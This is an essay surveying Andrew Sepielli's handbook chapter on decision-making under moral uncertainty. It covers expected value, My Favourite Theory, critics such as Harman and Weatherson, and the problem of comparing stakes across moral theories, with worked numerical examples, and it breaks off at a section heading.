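# Andrew Sepielli's Handbook Chapter on Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty

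## The chapter and the question it asks

*Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* is a survey chapter by Andrew Sepielli, a philosopher at the University of Toronto. Routledge published it in 2018 in the *Handbook of Moral Epistemology* (pages 508 to 521), a volume about moral knowledge and belief edited by Aaron Zimmerman, Karen Jones and Mark Timmons. Some people call the chapter "Moral Uncertainty". People often have to act while unsure which moral view is true, and Sepielli asks whether they should handle that doubt the way they already handle doubt about elections or natural disasters.

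Moral uncertainty here means being unsure what is right even when one knows all the relevant non-moral facts. Theisen's (2024) psychology thesis, *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, uses two cases to distinguish this from factual uncertainty. A truck driver who does not know whether anyone is standing in front of the truck lacks a fact, and could get out and look. A restaurant customer thinking about a steak may be certain that the animal lived well and died by the best current methods, but still not know whether animals have a moral status that makes it wrong to treat them as livestock, and learning more about the farm would not settle that question.

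### The asteroid

Sepielli starts with a case that involves no moral doubt. According to the best science, a massive asteroid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting Earth in 20 years and wiping out humanity. Engineers could build a device to deflect it, but they would have to build it now, and it would cost a million dollars. Sepielli writes that we should obviously pay, even though there is a 99.9% chance that the asteroid would miss us anyway.

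The usual way to justify this is by expected value. We multiply an option's value in each possible case by the probability of that case, then add the results. Suppose the device is sure to work, and let V be the dollar value of averting extinction. Building it has an expected benefit of 0.001 × V and costs $1,000,000, so building it is better whenever V is more than one billion dollars. That is about 12.5 cents for each of the roughly eight billion people alive, so the answer is clear without a careful estimate of V.

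But Sepielli does not rest the case on expected value. Risk-averse and risk-seeking rules can also lead to building the device, as can more elaborate theories for people whose probabilities are imprecise. He leaves open which of these to use and what the probabilities are. The case does rule out the policy of acting on whichever hypothesis is most likely. Here that hypothesis, by 999 to 1, is that no asteroid is coming, which would make the device a waste of money.

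The "should" in the verdict is also ambiguous. If the asteroid was always going to miss, then building the device was a mistake in the sense philosophers call objective rightness, which is what there is in fact most reason to do. We should build it in the sense of subjective rightness, which is what it makes sense to do given one's uncertainty. An act can be subjectively right even when the person choosing knows it is not objectively right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024) illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Jill, can treat a minor skin complaint with drug A, which will relieve it without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other will kill the patient, and she cannot tell which is which. If a partial cure scores 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, then drug A has an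 expected value of 90, while B and C each come to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0. Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows for certain that it is not the best of the three drugs.

### From asteroids to meat

Sepielli then turns from factual doubts, such as those about asteroids and drugs, to moral doubts, where the possible implications are more striking. Perhaps the mere chance that killing animals for food is wrong is reason enough not to do it. Perhaps we should radically change the criminal justice system if there is any reason to suspect that retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer for what they did, is mistaken. Or perhaps most of us should give far more to charity, because a very demanding moral theory might be right.

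Sepielli rightly puts a "maybe" in front of each of these cases, because some resemble the asteroid case more than others. Eating meat is the most similar. If animals count for as much as some people think, eating them is a grave wrong; if they do not, a person who abstains has given up only some pleasant dinners. Punishment is less similar, because a committed retributivist thinks that letting a murderer off is itself a serious injustice. There is then a possible serious wrong on both sides, so a small chance of error does little to settle what to do. The charity case is in between, since someone who gives more than morality requires has wronged nobody but may have given up a good part of the life they wanted.

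The chapter examines moral uncertaintism, the view that we can and should treat moral uncertainty more or less as we treat uncertainty about ordinary facts. It does not assume expected value theory. An uncertaintist will apply whatever rule suits factual cases like the asteroid to moral cases like meat and prisons. An opponent therefore cannot refute uncertaintism by finding a flaw in expected value theory. But uncertaintism alone does not settle what the diner should order, because that depends on the rule and the numbers used. It is also not completely neutral between rules. Any rule that gets the asteroid right has to respond to how much is at stake as well as how likely it is, and in the moral case this means comparing the stakes on one theory with the stakes on another.

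In *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation*, Sepielli (2016) had used the same word for the weaker claim that, in one important sense, what a person should do depends on the probabilities of the various moral views. Someone could accept that claim, let the probabilities decide which theory to follow, and then ignore every other theory. That person would be an uncertaintist by the 2016 definition, but not by the chapter's unless they were also prepared to leave the asteroid alone.

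### Following one's favourite theory

My Favourite Theory is the rule that one should follow the single moral theory one finds most probable. Gustafsson (2022) points out in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that this matches what many people already do, since they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly.

A simple example shows how it differs from expected value. The example adds numbers to a case that Gustafsson states more generally. Someone has a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.6 in moral theory T1 and 0.4 in its rival T2, and can go "up" or "down".

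| Option | Value on T1 (credence 0.6) | Value on T2 (credence 0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4 |

A follower of My Favourite Theory goes up, because T1 is the favourite and up is better according to T1. Someone who maximises expected value goes down, because up gains only one unit if T1 is true and loses three if T2 is. They would go up only if their credence in T1 were above 0.75.

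Defenders of My Favourite Theory have a good reply. The last column adds units of value on T1 to units of value on T2, but neither theory provides a rate for converting one into the other. Without such a rate, it is meaningless to say that more is at stake on T2, so the objection fails. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, built their case on this point. They also argued that the rule leads to consistent choices over time, while its main rivals either are open to moral versions of the money pump (a series of trades, each attractive, that leaves the trader worse off) or need a non-arbitrary way to compare theories.

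Eight years later Gustafsson gave up the view because of a problem about choices over time. In the problem case, you start with a credence of 0.5 in each theory. A new paper is about to come out with a strong argument for one of them, but you do not know which. If it favours T1, your credence in T1 will rise to 0.6 and you will face the choice in the table. If it favours T2, your credence in T2 will rise to 0.6 and you will face the same choice with the theories swapped, so that up is worth 5 on T2 and 1 on T1, and down is still worth 4 on both. A follower of My Favourite Theory will go up either way.

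If T1 is true, the probability that the paper favours it is 0.6. This is the chance that T1 is true and the paper supports it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), divided by the prior credence of 0.5 in T1. So on T1, always going up has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always going down has a value of 4. The cases are symmetrical, so the sums on T2 are the same. Before the paper arrives, you can therefore be certain that, whichever theory is true, your plan is worse in expectation than another plan open to you. This result doesn't depend on comparing a unit on T1 with a unit on T2, so the old reply doesn't help.

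The choice you face depends on what the paper argues, which is a little odd, but Gustafsson constructs a longer case without that feature, and the outcome is the same. He also considers letting the agent fix a plan at the start and stick to it. That would avoid the trap, but only by having a supposedly conscientious person disregard new moral evidence. The problem also affects other methods that make no comparisons between theories, including My Favourite Option, the rule of doing whatever is most likely to be right.

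Gustafsson still has reservations about expected value, because he thinks the exchange rates between theories are arbitrary. But he argues that someone who picks a rate and keeps to it will at least escape the trap, so maximising expected moral value "might still be our best approach". He also leaves open whether rationality requires moral certainty, though he admits that such a requirement would not help anyone who lacks certainty. The retraction matters for Sepielli's question because My Favourite Theory had seemed an easy way to take moral doubt seriously without comparing theories. It turns out to have problems of its own, and according to Theisen, philosophers have largely abandoned it.

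### Precursors, earlier work and reception

Catholic theologians of the late Middle Ages and the early modern period were the first to formulate rules for acting under moral doubt. They called these rules "reflex principles" and were concerned with guilt. Under Bartolomeo de Medina's "Probabilism", an act is not formally sinful so long as there is a reasonable probability that it is permitted. In the seventeenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, permissive Jesuits argued with Jansenists, who held that one must avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong. In the steak case, Medina's rule permits eating the steak and the Jansenist rule forbids it. Stated this simply, neither rule gives any weight to how wrong the act would be if it were wrong, which is what decides the asteroid case.

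The modern debate took off with Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), and Sepielli joined it with *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2006). He found the book's argument that we should maximise "expected moral rightness" generally convincing, but objected to Lockhart's way of putting theories on a common scale, which gives them equal stakes in every situation. In *What to do when you don't know what to do* (2009), Sepielli defended a version of expected value that attaches probabilities to claims of the form "A is better than B". He also proposed comparing theories through rankings of actions that they share, a method he gives up in the chapter. His doctoral dissertation, *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'* (2010), argued against simply doing what is most likely to be right, because this ignores how bad the mistake would be.

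After that he mostly answered difficulties. In *What to do when you don't know what to do when you...* (Sepielli, 2014), he dealt with doubt about the decision rule itself. He replied to Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden in the 2016 paper, and to Elizabeth Harman in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting* (Sepielli, 2017). All three critics deny that moral doubt bears on what one should do in the way uncertaintists suppose. The chapter is noticeably more guarded than the 2009 and 2010 papers. Sepielli had defended expected value for years, but here he defends only the parity between moral and factual doubt.

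Sepielli's chapter has been downloaded much more often than it has been cited. PhilArchive, which hosts the manuscript, listed two citations in December 2024 and 1,643 downloads in November 2025. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry's bibliography lists seven other works by Sepielli but not this one. Theisen's thesis calls the whole research programme "moral uncertaintism", but takes the term from papers by Harman and Sepielli, and its main reference list includes four of Sepielli's other works but not the chapter. People who write on the subject mostly cite the research papers, as one might expect with a handbook survey.

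### The three worries

Sepielli tests uncertaintism against three objections. The first is that moral claims may not have probabilities between 0 and 1. Few people would object to an 83% chance that a candidate wins an election, but many would be suspicious of a 35% chance that utilitarianism is true. Sepielli's answer relies on what he calls epistemic probability, the kind people mention when they express their confidence without reporting it. The second objection is that there may be no way to compare how much is at stake on competing theories, a problem that long sustained support for My Favourite Theory. The third is that a person may be unsure which rule to use under moral uncertainty, then unsure what to do about that, and so on without end.

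Sepielli knows that critics have raised other objections, but he writes that he picked these because they generate "the greatest cause for concern from the least controversial starting-points". That may explain why he gives so little room to normative externalism, the view that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever that person believes or has reason to believe about them. Its defenders start from contested claims about motive and blame, and Sepielli had already answered two of them at length elsewhere. In the chapter, he cites Harman's work to support a point about culpability and lists Weatherson's only under further reading.

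## Giving moral claims a probability, and why critics say it should not matter

We need a probability for each moral theory if we are to weigh them the way we weigh the risk of an asteroid strike. Some people will object to an exact figure such as 35% for utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Sepielli replies that an uncertaintist can give an imprecise probability instead, such as "somewhere between a fifth and a half". A harder objection is that any figure strictly between 0 and 1 looks wrong, because the probability of utilitarianism seems to be 1 if the theory is true and 0 if it is false.

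### What a 35% chance could mean

A 35% probability that utilitarianism is true is hard to interpret as a chance out in the world, a measure of how easily things could have gone either way. Basic moral claims are usually thought to be necessarily true or necessarily false, so the chance would be 1 or 0. The 35% can't be a frequency either, like the share of tosses on which a coin lands heads, because basic moral claims are timeless and so aren't true on some occasions and false on others. It is also hard to interpret as the confidence a fully rational person would have, because it is arguably irrational to be anything less than certain of the correct moral theory.

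The remaining option is to read the probability of utilitarianism as the degree to which the evidence supports it. This works if evidence for basic moral claims comes in degrees. But on one account, evidence is whatever rules out some of the ways the world could have been. A basic moral truth, if it is necessary, holds in all of them, so ruling some out does not support it.

The easiest answer is that the 35% is somebody's credence, since people plainly have partial confidence in moral claims. Sepielli thinks this answer is not exactly wrong, but that credences cannot serve either of the two purposes philosophers want a theory of moral uncertainty to serve.

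One purpose of assigning probabilities to moral claims is to help settle who deserves blame. Blame seems to depend on how well-grounded the wrongdoer's confidence is. If it depended on the wrongdoer's own credences, a Nazi who was very confident in his moral view would escape blame for atrocities, which Sepielli calls absurd.

The other job is to guide action. Someone who is sure that it is raining follows the rule "if it is raining, take an umbrella", not "if I believe that it is raining, take an umbrella". They consider the weather rather than their own beliefs, and it would be odd if people who were only fairly sure had to consider their beliefs instead.

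### Expressing a belief and reporting it

"It is raining" expresses a belief, while "I believe that it is raining" reports one. The truth of the first depends on the weather, and the truth of the second depends on what the speaker believes. Sepielli's view is that "There is a 0.7 chance that Elizabeth Warren will win" expresses a partial belief in the way that "It is raining" expresses a full one, whereas "I am 70% confident that Warren will win" only reports a partial belief. He calls the probability in the "0.7 chance" sentence an epistemic probability. It is not something that exists in the world in addition to Warren and the voters. It is also not an objective chance, because someone who asserts an objective chance of 0.7 is expressing a full belief about chances.

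Sepielli holds that a statement of epistemic probability, like "Warren will win", expresses the speaker's state of mind but can be true or false whatever anyone believes. The Nazi's confidence in Nazi morality therefore does not make it probable. A person who acts on the thought "there is a fair chance that this is wrong" only needs to have that credence, not to inspect it.

This rules out some things that epistemic probabilities might depend on, but we still need to know what they do depend on, because the Nazi can say, as sincerely as anyone, that there is a 0.95 chance that he is right.

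Sepielli's examples give some idea of how a moral claim can become more probable without becoming certain. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push someone off a bridge into its path. According to the Doctrine of Double Effect, roughly, harm intended as a means is harder to justify than harm merely foreseen. If the doctrine is false, one supposed reason against pushing disappears, and the claim that one ought to push becomes more probable. But its probability does not rise to 1, because there may be another reason against pushing, perhaps to do with the causal relations between the people involved. Similarly, if simpler moral theories are more plausible, other things being equal, and well-being is at least one of the things that matter, then utilitarianism becomes more probable but not certain.

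I think this is enough to cast doubt on the idea that a moral claim must have probability 1 or 0. But from the examples we can learn only whether a probability rises or falls, not its value or even a range.

### Why some moral truths would be harder to reach

Every truth has a probability of 1 relative to all the facts. But relative to some oddly chosen subset of the facts, an ordinary coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, and Sepielli is more likely than Warren to become president. We need a principled way to choose which facts to count if we want sensible probabilities between 0 and 1.

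For coin tosses and elections, we might leave future events out of the evidence, or facts beyond our reach, such as the coin's microphysical structure. Neither exclusion works for basic moral claims, which are not about the future and have no features too small to see. We might instead leave out any fact that is at least as hard to discover as the claim in question, because evidence should be easier to discover than the claim it supports. But many philosophers think we can know moral truths a priori, by reflection alone. If so, it is unclear why one moral truth would be harder to discover than another.

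Sepielli sketches an answer but doesn't develop it. Philosophers would have to identify how people gain moral knowledge, then work out which moral facts are easier to learn that way. He finds it plausible that some moral facts are harder to learn than others.

Mathematics offers some support for giving moral claims a probability. Each digit of pi is necessarily what it is, and we can know it by calculation alone, yet someone who has not worked out the millionth digit can sensibly give a one-in-ten chance that it is 7. The millionth digit is harder to work out than the tenth because the calculation is longer, but ethics has no agreed calculation whose steps we could count.

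Sepielli's account also contains some tension. He recommends epistemic probability partly because it implies nothing about evidence, but when he discusses accessibility he allows that it may depend on "something like evidence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an "ought" relative to a person's beliefs from an "ought" relative to their evidence, and Sepielli's view is closer to the second than his talk of expressing credences suggests. He has a good reply to the charge that intermediate moral probabilities make no sense, but he does not yet explain what determines them.

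### Blame, and the father who will not teach his daughter to drive

Normative externalists can accept that moral claims have probabilities, but they deny that these probabilities bear on what a person should do. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argues that some factual truths may be impossible to know even in principle, whereas moral truths never are, so the reasons for taking factual uncertainty into account do not apply to moral uncertainty. Externalism is still a prominent rival to uncertaintism, but Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, objects that externalism ignores how much is at stake.

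Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, begins with a case about blame. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure, but it is poison. We don't blame her, because she did what she should have, given her beliefs. Harman concludes that a person is blameworthy for an act only if it was subjectively wrong. If subjective rightness depends on moral credences, then someone who is certain of a false moral view and acts on it does what they subjectively should, and so is not blameworthy.

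Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its financial interests. Harman thinks it is clearly wrong to excuse him for this. Unlike Anne, who had no idea that she was poisoning anyone, Max knows that he is killing innocent people. Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy, because it shows that he does not care enough about what matters.

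Harman's alternative is that what a person subjectively should do usually depends on their non-moral beliefs together with the moral theory that is actually true. Two of Harman's cases show the difference:

- Barbara, a police officer at a shooting range, has promised to practise. She is 90% sure that she ought to shoot and 10% sure that shooting would be gravely wrong, because a cleaner may be behind the targets.
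- Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he ought to, but he has been listening to a conservative speaker and is 10% sure that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong.

Barbara should obviously hold her fire. To maximise expected value, Bob should refuse to teach Sue if teaching her is more than nine times as bad on the conservative view as refusing is on the liberal view. Harman says that he should teach her anyway, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he didn't. Barbara risks shooting someone, whereas Bob knows all the relevant facts, and the only risk he takes is that a false view about women might be true.

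In the 2017 reply, Sepielli relies on epistemic probability instead of the agent's credences. Bob may give the conservative view a 10% chance, but Sepielli puts its epistemic probability at about zero, because he thinks morality is about things like pleasure, pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role". He concludes that Bob should teach Sue. Sepielli is more tentative about blame, but he writes that someone who accepts a complicated theory with a hidden inconsistency has failed in cleverness, while the father has failed in character. He suggests that a moral belief may excuse someone to the extent that the things they believe to be valuable probably are.

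This deals with Bob, but I don't think it defeats the argument from blame. Harman had already considered the reply that justified moral credences matter, rather than actual ones. Max might have thought about morality as much as most people do, taken opposing arguments seriously, and still hold his view because others told him it was true. If testimony can justify moral beliefs, Max's may be justified, and Harman would still blame him. Sepielli could reply that Max's view is improbable however he came by it. But then probability plays much the same role as truth in determining blame, and Sepielli's position on blame is not far from Harman's.

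### False or uninteresting

Uncertaintists often say there is no real dispute, because they are using "should" in a different sense. Harman answers with a dilemma. If this "should" takes account of everything the person believes, then uncertaintism is false, as the case of Mary is meant to show. Mary trusts a bad way of reasoning that would lead her to believe some claim P. Her trust does not make the reasoning good, so she should not believe P, even when we take that trust into account.

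If "should" instead means "should, given only one's moral beliefs," then uncertaintism may be true, but it is uninteresting. Similarly, suppose Nora knows that scientists agree the Earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it is only 6,000 years old. It is true that she should believe Tom if she goes by his word alone, but nobody needs to know that.

Sepielli agrees about Nora. He argues that the trouble with her "should" is that going by Tom's word alone serves no purpose, not that it ignores some of her information. Going by the probabilities of moral claims does serve a purpose. A traveller at an unmarked fork who doesn't know which road leads to town can only choose the best attempt at finding it. In the same way, someone who wants to do what there is most reason to do, but doesn't know what that is, can only choose the best try at it. For Sepielli, the subjectively right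 act is the best try at doing what one has objective reason to do. Harman's rule cannot identify a best try for someone in moral doubt, because applying it requires them to know which theory is true.

Sepielli concedes that it is not rational for Mary to conclude P relative to her starting beliefs, but he holds that it is rational relative to her belief about what supports what. He denies that there is any further answer about what is most rational overall, and he says the same about action. One act may be right given Mary's or Bob's factual beliefs and the true moral theory, while another is right given the probabilities of the various theories. Sepielli therefore accepts Harman's "should", and the remaining dispute is whether Sepielli's "should" matters too.

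I think the best-try account answers the charge that uncertaintism is uninteresting, since anyone who has been seriously unsure whether to end a pregnancy or eat meat has faced the question it addresses. But it fits badly with the reply about Bob. Sepielli writes that an act cannot be my best try unless I am sure that it is. Given his 10% credence and the stakes as he sees them, Bob may well be sure that his best try is to refuse to teach Sue. The epistemic probabilities, however, favour teaching her. This seems to leave Bob with no subjectively right act, because teaching Sue would not be his best try and refusing would go against the epistemic probabilities. Sepielli could say that the probabilities as Bob sees them guide his action while the epistemic ones determine whether he is to blame, but then no single notion of rightness would cover both action and blame.

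### Caring about rightness as such

In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) denies that moral recklessness is a wrong. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake and would be wrong to add a powder that is probably sweetener but might be arsenic, even if it turned out to be sweetener. Martha thinks eating meat is probably fine but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson says she does nothing wrong by eating a steak unless eating meat really is wrong.

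Weatherson's reason has to do with motives. Martha does not value the cow's interests, so if she turned the steak down, it would have to be out of a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. The philosopher Michael Smith had called this kind of motivation a fetish, because good people care about honesty, justice and their friends, and not just about doing what is right. Weatherson compares Martha to a man who expects no benefit from visiting an art gallery but goes anyway, just because a theory of well-being he doubts counts appreciating art as part of a good life. Hedden makes a similar argument more briefly.

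Sepielli replied in 2016 that Martha need not be moved by rightness. If she has a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters, the suffering itself can move her, though less than if she were sure. Smith's own later account allows for this, since it makes the force of a moral judgement depend on both how confident the person is and how important they think the matter is. Martha might also be moved by the thought that she could be doing something tantamount to murder. Weatherson accepts that concern for richer moral notions like this is not fetishistic, but he has vices such as cowardice in mind and says that other considerations can easily outweigh them, which is much less plausible for murder.

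Even if Martha is moved only by rightness when she is in doubt, Smith's criticism does not fit her, because he was criticising people who never have any other basic motive. She can still care directly about her friends, or about justice, when she is not in doubt. It is also hard to see what she could do instead. If she follows no rule for dealing with her doubt, she takes what Sepielli calls a "leap of faith", which hardly looks like a better motive. And even a bad motive would not show that the rule is false, while choosing a different act just to avoid having a bad motive is an odder fetish than Martha's.

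I think these replies succeed, and that the objection from motivation is much weaker than the one from blame. Sepielli also has a good argument that moral uncertainty matters. Sometimes we ought to think more about a moral question just because it is hard and unsettled, as scientists ought to keep studying a supplement whose health effects are still unclear. That applies even to people who already have the right answer. Weatherson can explain why people with mistaken moral views should think again, but not why people with correct ones should.

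### The angel's present

In 2020 Podgorski, in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, went on the offensive against externalism. In his main example an angel brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She knows that the angel is honest and understands perfectly what is good. From a squeal inside, she can tell that opening the box will release one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. Heloise, an ethics professor, has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories of value:

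| Creature released | Value on Theory A | Value on Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Azzip | +1 | −2 |
| Buzzip | −2 | +1 |

Theory A is in fact true, so the box contains an azzip, but Heloise can only give each creature a 0.5 chance. An externalist who maximises expected value combines Heloise's factual credences with the values on the true theory. Opening the box then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and leaving it shut has an expected value of 0, so the externalist concludes that she should leave it shut. But Heloise knows that opening it is better whichever theory is true, so the externalist has recommended an act that she is certain is morally worse.

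A different attitude to risk won't solve this problem. If an equally honest and knowledgeable devil brought a box and promised something very bad, Heloise's credences about the creature inside would again be 0.5 each. Anyone who looked only at those credences would have to treat the two boxes alike.

Uncertaintists can make the same mistake, but they can correct it by using the probability of each creature *given* each theory. If Theory A is true, the angel's box must contain an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it must contain a buzzip. Either way, opening it is worth +1, and opening the devil's box is worth −2. Podgorski notes that Sepielli's 2009 rule already gives the right answers.

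Externalists cannot make this correction, because it includes moral credences in the calculation. They might say instead that it is never rational to be unsure of a moral truth. That is implausible, and Harman, herself an externalist, insists that ethics is hard.

Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, replies that Podgorski's sum leaves out Heloise's knowledge that a trustworthy angel has told her the result will be very good. The angel's testimony is an ordinary fact, so externalists can use it, which gives them +1 for the angel's box and −2 for the devil's. Robinson compares this to taking a pie from a friend who nearly always brings you pies you enjoy. You don't need to know how the bakery names its pies to know that you should eat this one.

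The comparison isn't quite fair to Podgorski. Which pie tastes good is just another fact you are unsure of, whereas for the externalist the true theory already fixes the value of releasing a buzzip at −2. Heloise also thinks there may well be a buzzip in the box. To get +1, the externalist has to let her act on knowing only that the result will be good, not what is good about it. That is very close to the motive Weatherson calls a fetish, so an externalist who gives Robinson's answer can hardly press Weatherson's objection too.

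Robinson also describes a case that is harder for externalists to handle. You have an urgent message for your friend Zoe, who is wiser than you and spends her Saturdays on whatever cause she judges worthiest. If relieving poverty matters most, she is probably at the homeless shelter. If building relationships matters most, she is probably helping her new neighbours move in. Her location is a factual question, but your answer depends on your moral credences. Robinson suggests that externalists call moral uncertainty irrelevant only in the sense that the best method for deciding what to do does not use it directly. In this case the method would use only the chances of finding Zoe in each place.

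Robinson admits that this looks like a concession, because your moral credences can now change what you should do by changing where you expect to find Zoe. The aim is only to show that externalism is coherent. Externalists who accept the suggestion can still refuse to hedge between moral theories, but they can no longer say that moral doubt never affects what a person should do.

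## Comparing how much is at stake on different moral theories

In the asteroid case, one scale covers everything that matters. However unsure people are about morality, losing a million dollars is trivial compared with the end of humanity on every moral view they find plausible. Sepielli warns that there may be no such scale when the uncertainty is about morality itself. As defenders of My Favourite Theory point out, moral theories do not seem to include a rate for converting their units into those of a rival theory. Weighing theories by their stakes requires intertheoretic comparisons, which relate the size of a value difference on one theory to the size of a value difference on another.

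*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) sets out a general argument that such comparisons are meaningless. Suppose that on some theory the gap between A and B is as big as the gap between B and C. One natural way to understand this is that, on that theory, getting B for certain is as good as an even chance of A or C. A complete ranking of such gambles fixes the ratio between any two gaps, but not the unit, because we can multiply all the numbers the theory assigns to options by ten without changing the ranking. So if a moral theory is nothing more than its ranking, there is no fact about whether one of its units is bigger than a unit on another theory.

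### Buying factory-farmed meat

Sepielli's example is someone unsure whether to buy factory-farmed meat. They are certain that buying it does a little good, because it slightly raises farm workers' wages. But they also think that mistreating animals may be morally equivalent to mistreating humans. Sepielli compares the purchase with three other acts:

- A: harmlessly raising the wages of unskilled workers
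- B: buying an alternative to factory-farmed meat
- C: paying for the cruel treatment of human beings

Buying the meat is morally equivalent to A on Theory 1 and to C on Theory 2. On both theories, A is slightly better than B, and B is much better than C.

Sepielli gives no figures, so the ones here are made up to illustrate the problem. Suppose that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 20, and the shopper has a credence of 0.9 in Theory 1 and 0.1 in Theory 2. The table compares buying the meat with buying the alternative, first with both theories on the same scale and then with every gap on Theory 1 multiplied by ten.

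| Scale | Theory 1 (credence 0.9) | Theory 2 (credence 0.1) | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both | +1 | −20 | 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 |
| Theory 1 stretched tenfold | +10 | −20 | 9 − 2 = +7 |

In the table's first row the shopper should not buy the meat, and in the second the shopper should, although neither theory's ranking has changed. Any stretch of more than about 2.2 reverses the verdict.

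### Giving every theory equal stakes

Ted Lockhart's solution, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, treats the best option in a situation as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. But if all the options are equally right on a theory, they all count as maximally right on that theory. Lockhart compared the principle to counting every voter's ballot equally, however strongly each voter feels.

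In the meat case there are only two options, so on each theory one scores 1 and the other 0. Overall, buying the meat gets 0.9 and the alternative gets 0.1. In every choice between two options, the principle favors whichever is more likely to be right and ignores how bad a mistake would be, even though the reason for wanting comparisons was to take that into account.

With more options, the principle can also go wrong over time. Suppose the shopper visits one shop on Monday and another on Tuesday. Tuesday's meat does slightly more for wages and involves slightly less cruelty. Tuesday's shop also stocks a product made by treating humans cruelly, and buying it is worse than the alternative by 20 on both theories.

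| Buying the meat, compared with the alternative | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | +1 | −20 |
| Tuesday | +1.1 | −19 |

On Monday the principle favours the meat, by 0.9 to 0.1. On Tuesday the third product widens the range on Theory 1, so the alternative now scores 20/21.1, or about 0.95. The totals are about 0.905 for the meat and 0.953 for the alternative, so the shopper buys the alternative. Buying meat only on Tuesday would have been better on Theory 1 (+1.1 instead of +1) and on Theory 2 (−19 instead of −20). The principle has led the shopper to a plan that is worse on both theories, because of a product they were never going to buy. Sepielli had already raised this kind of objection to Lockhart in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013).

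Sepielli's more basic objection is that Lockhart's principle is "exogenous", meaning that it imposes a comparison on the theories from outside instead of finding one in them. What a person should do would then depend partly on which method they had picked, which seems irrelevant. Calling the method fair does not help, because moral theories are not things one can treat fairly or unfairly.

One way to stop the verdict changing with the available options is to treat the best conceivable option as equally good on every theory, and the worst as equally bad. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that classical utilitarianism has no best or worst option, since there could always be more happiness or more suffering. In 2020, Owen Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord suggested equalising the variance instead, which measures how widely the values a theory assigns to options spread around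 their average. This works for some theories without a best or worst option. But there are infinitely many possible options, so the method requires deciding how much weight to give different sets of options, and there may be no principled way to do that.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance only for theories that cannot be compared, and they give a good example of why it should not replace comparisons we can make. One form of utilitarianism counts only humans, and another counts all sentient creatures, with each animal worth half a human. Intuitively, a world of 100 humans is worth 100 on both theories, and adding 800 animals raises the total to 500 on the second but leaves it unchanged on the first. If we rescale the theories so that their values span the same range across these two worlds and an empty one, the 100 humans are worth 100 on the first theory but only 20 on the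 second. Someone who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that humans matter only a fifth as much as they had thought.

### Shared rankings and shared values

Sepielli wants an "endogenous" method, which relies on features of the theories themselves. His 2009 proposal was of this kind. On both Theory 1 and Theory 2, the gap between B and C is 20 times the gap between A and B. He took this shared background ranking as a reason to treat the gap between A and B as the same size on both theories, which gives the −1.1 in the table.

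In the chapter he concedes to Toby Ord and Brian Hedden that this does not work, because two theories can agree about the ratio between gaps without agreeing about their size. The method also leads to contradictions. Here are two theories that rank five actions in the same order, with numbers added to Sepielli's diagram. (The manuscript's text calls them Theories 1 and 2 at this point, but the diagram labels them 3 and 4.)

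| Gap | Theory 3 | Theory 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 10 |
| B over C | 1 | 10 |
| C over D | 10 | 1 |
| D over E | 10 | 1 |

Within each theory, the top two gaps are equal to each other, and so are the bottom two. Applied to the top gaps, the 2009 method implies that one unit on Theory 3 is worth ten units on Theory 4. Applied to the bottom gaps, it implies that one unit on Theory 3 is worth a tenth of a unit on Theory 4, which contradicts the first result. MacAskill and colleagues get the same kind of contradiction from real theories by comparing utilitarianism with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. They also note that Sepielli had already given up the method in his 2010 dissertation.

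Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that we look at the values behind a shared ranking as well as the ranking itself. The shopper's two theories presumably agree about human pleasure and pain, equality and justice, and these make C so much worse than B. Sepielli thinks Ross's method is better than his own but open to the same objection, since two theories can agree about why one gap is 20 times another without agreeing about the size of either.

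Christian Tarsney later defended a similar idea for theories that overlap. Someone who is sure that pleasure matters, but unsure whether beauty does too, should give pleasure the same value on both theories. This advice is compelling, but Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, asks what would make pleasure equally valuable on both. If only pleasure is valuable, it is unclear why there should be any fact about how valuable it would have been if beauty had mattered too.

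### The pair of theories a person has in mind

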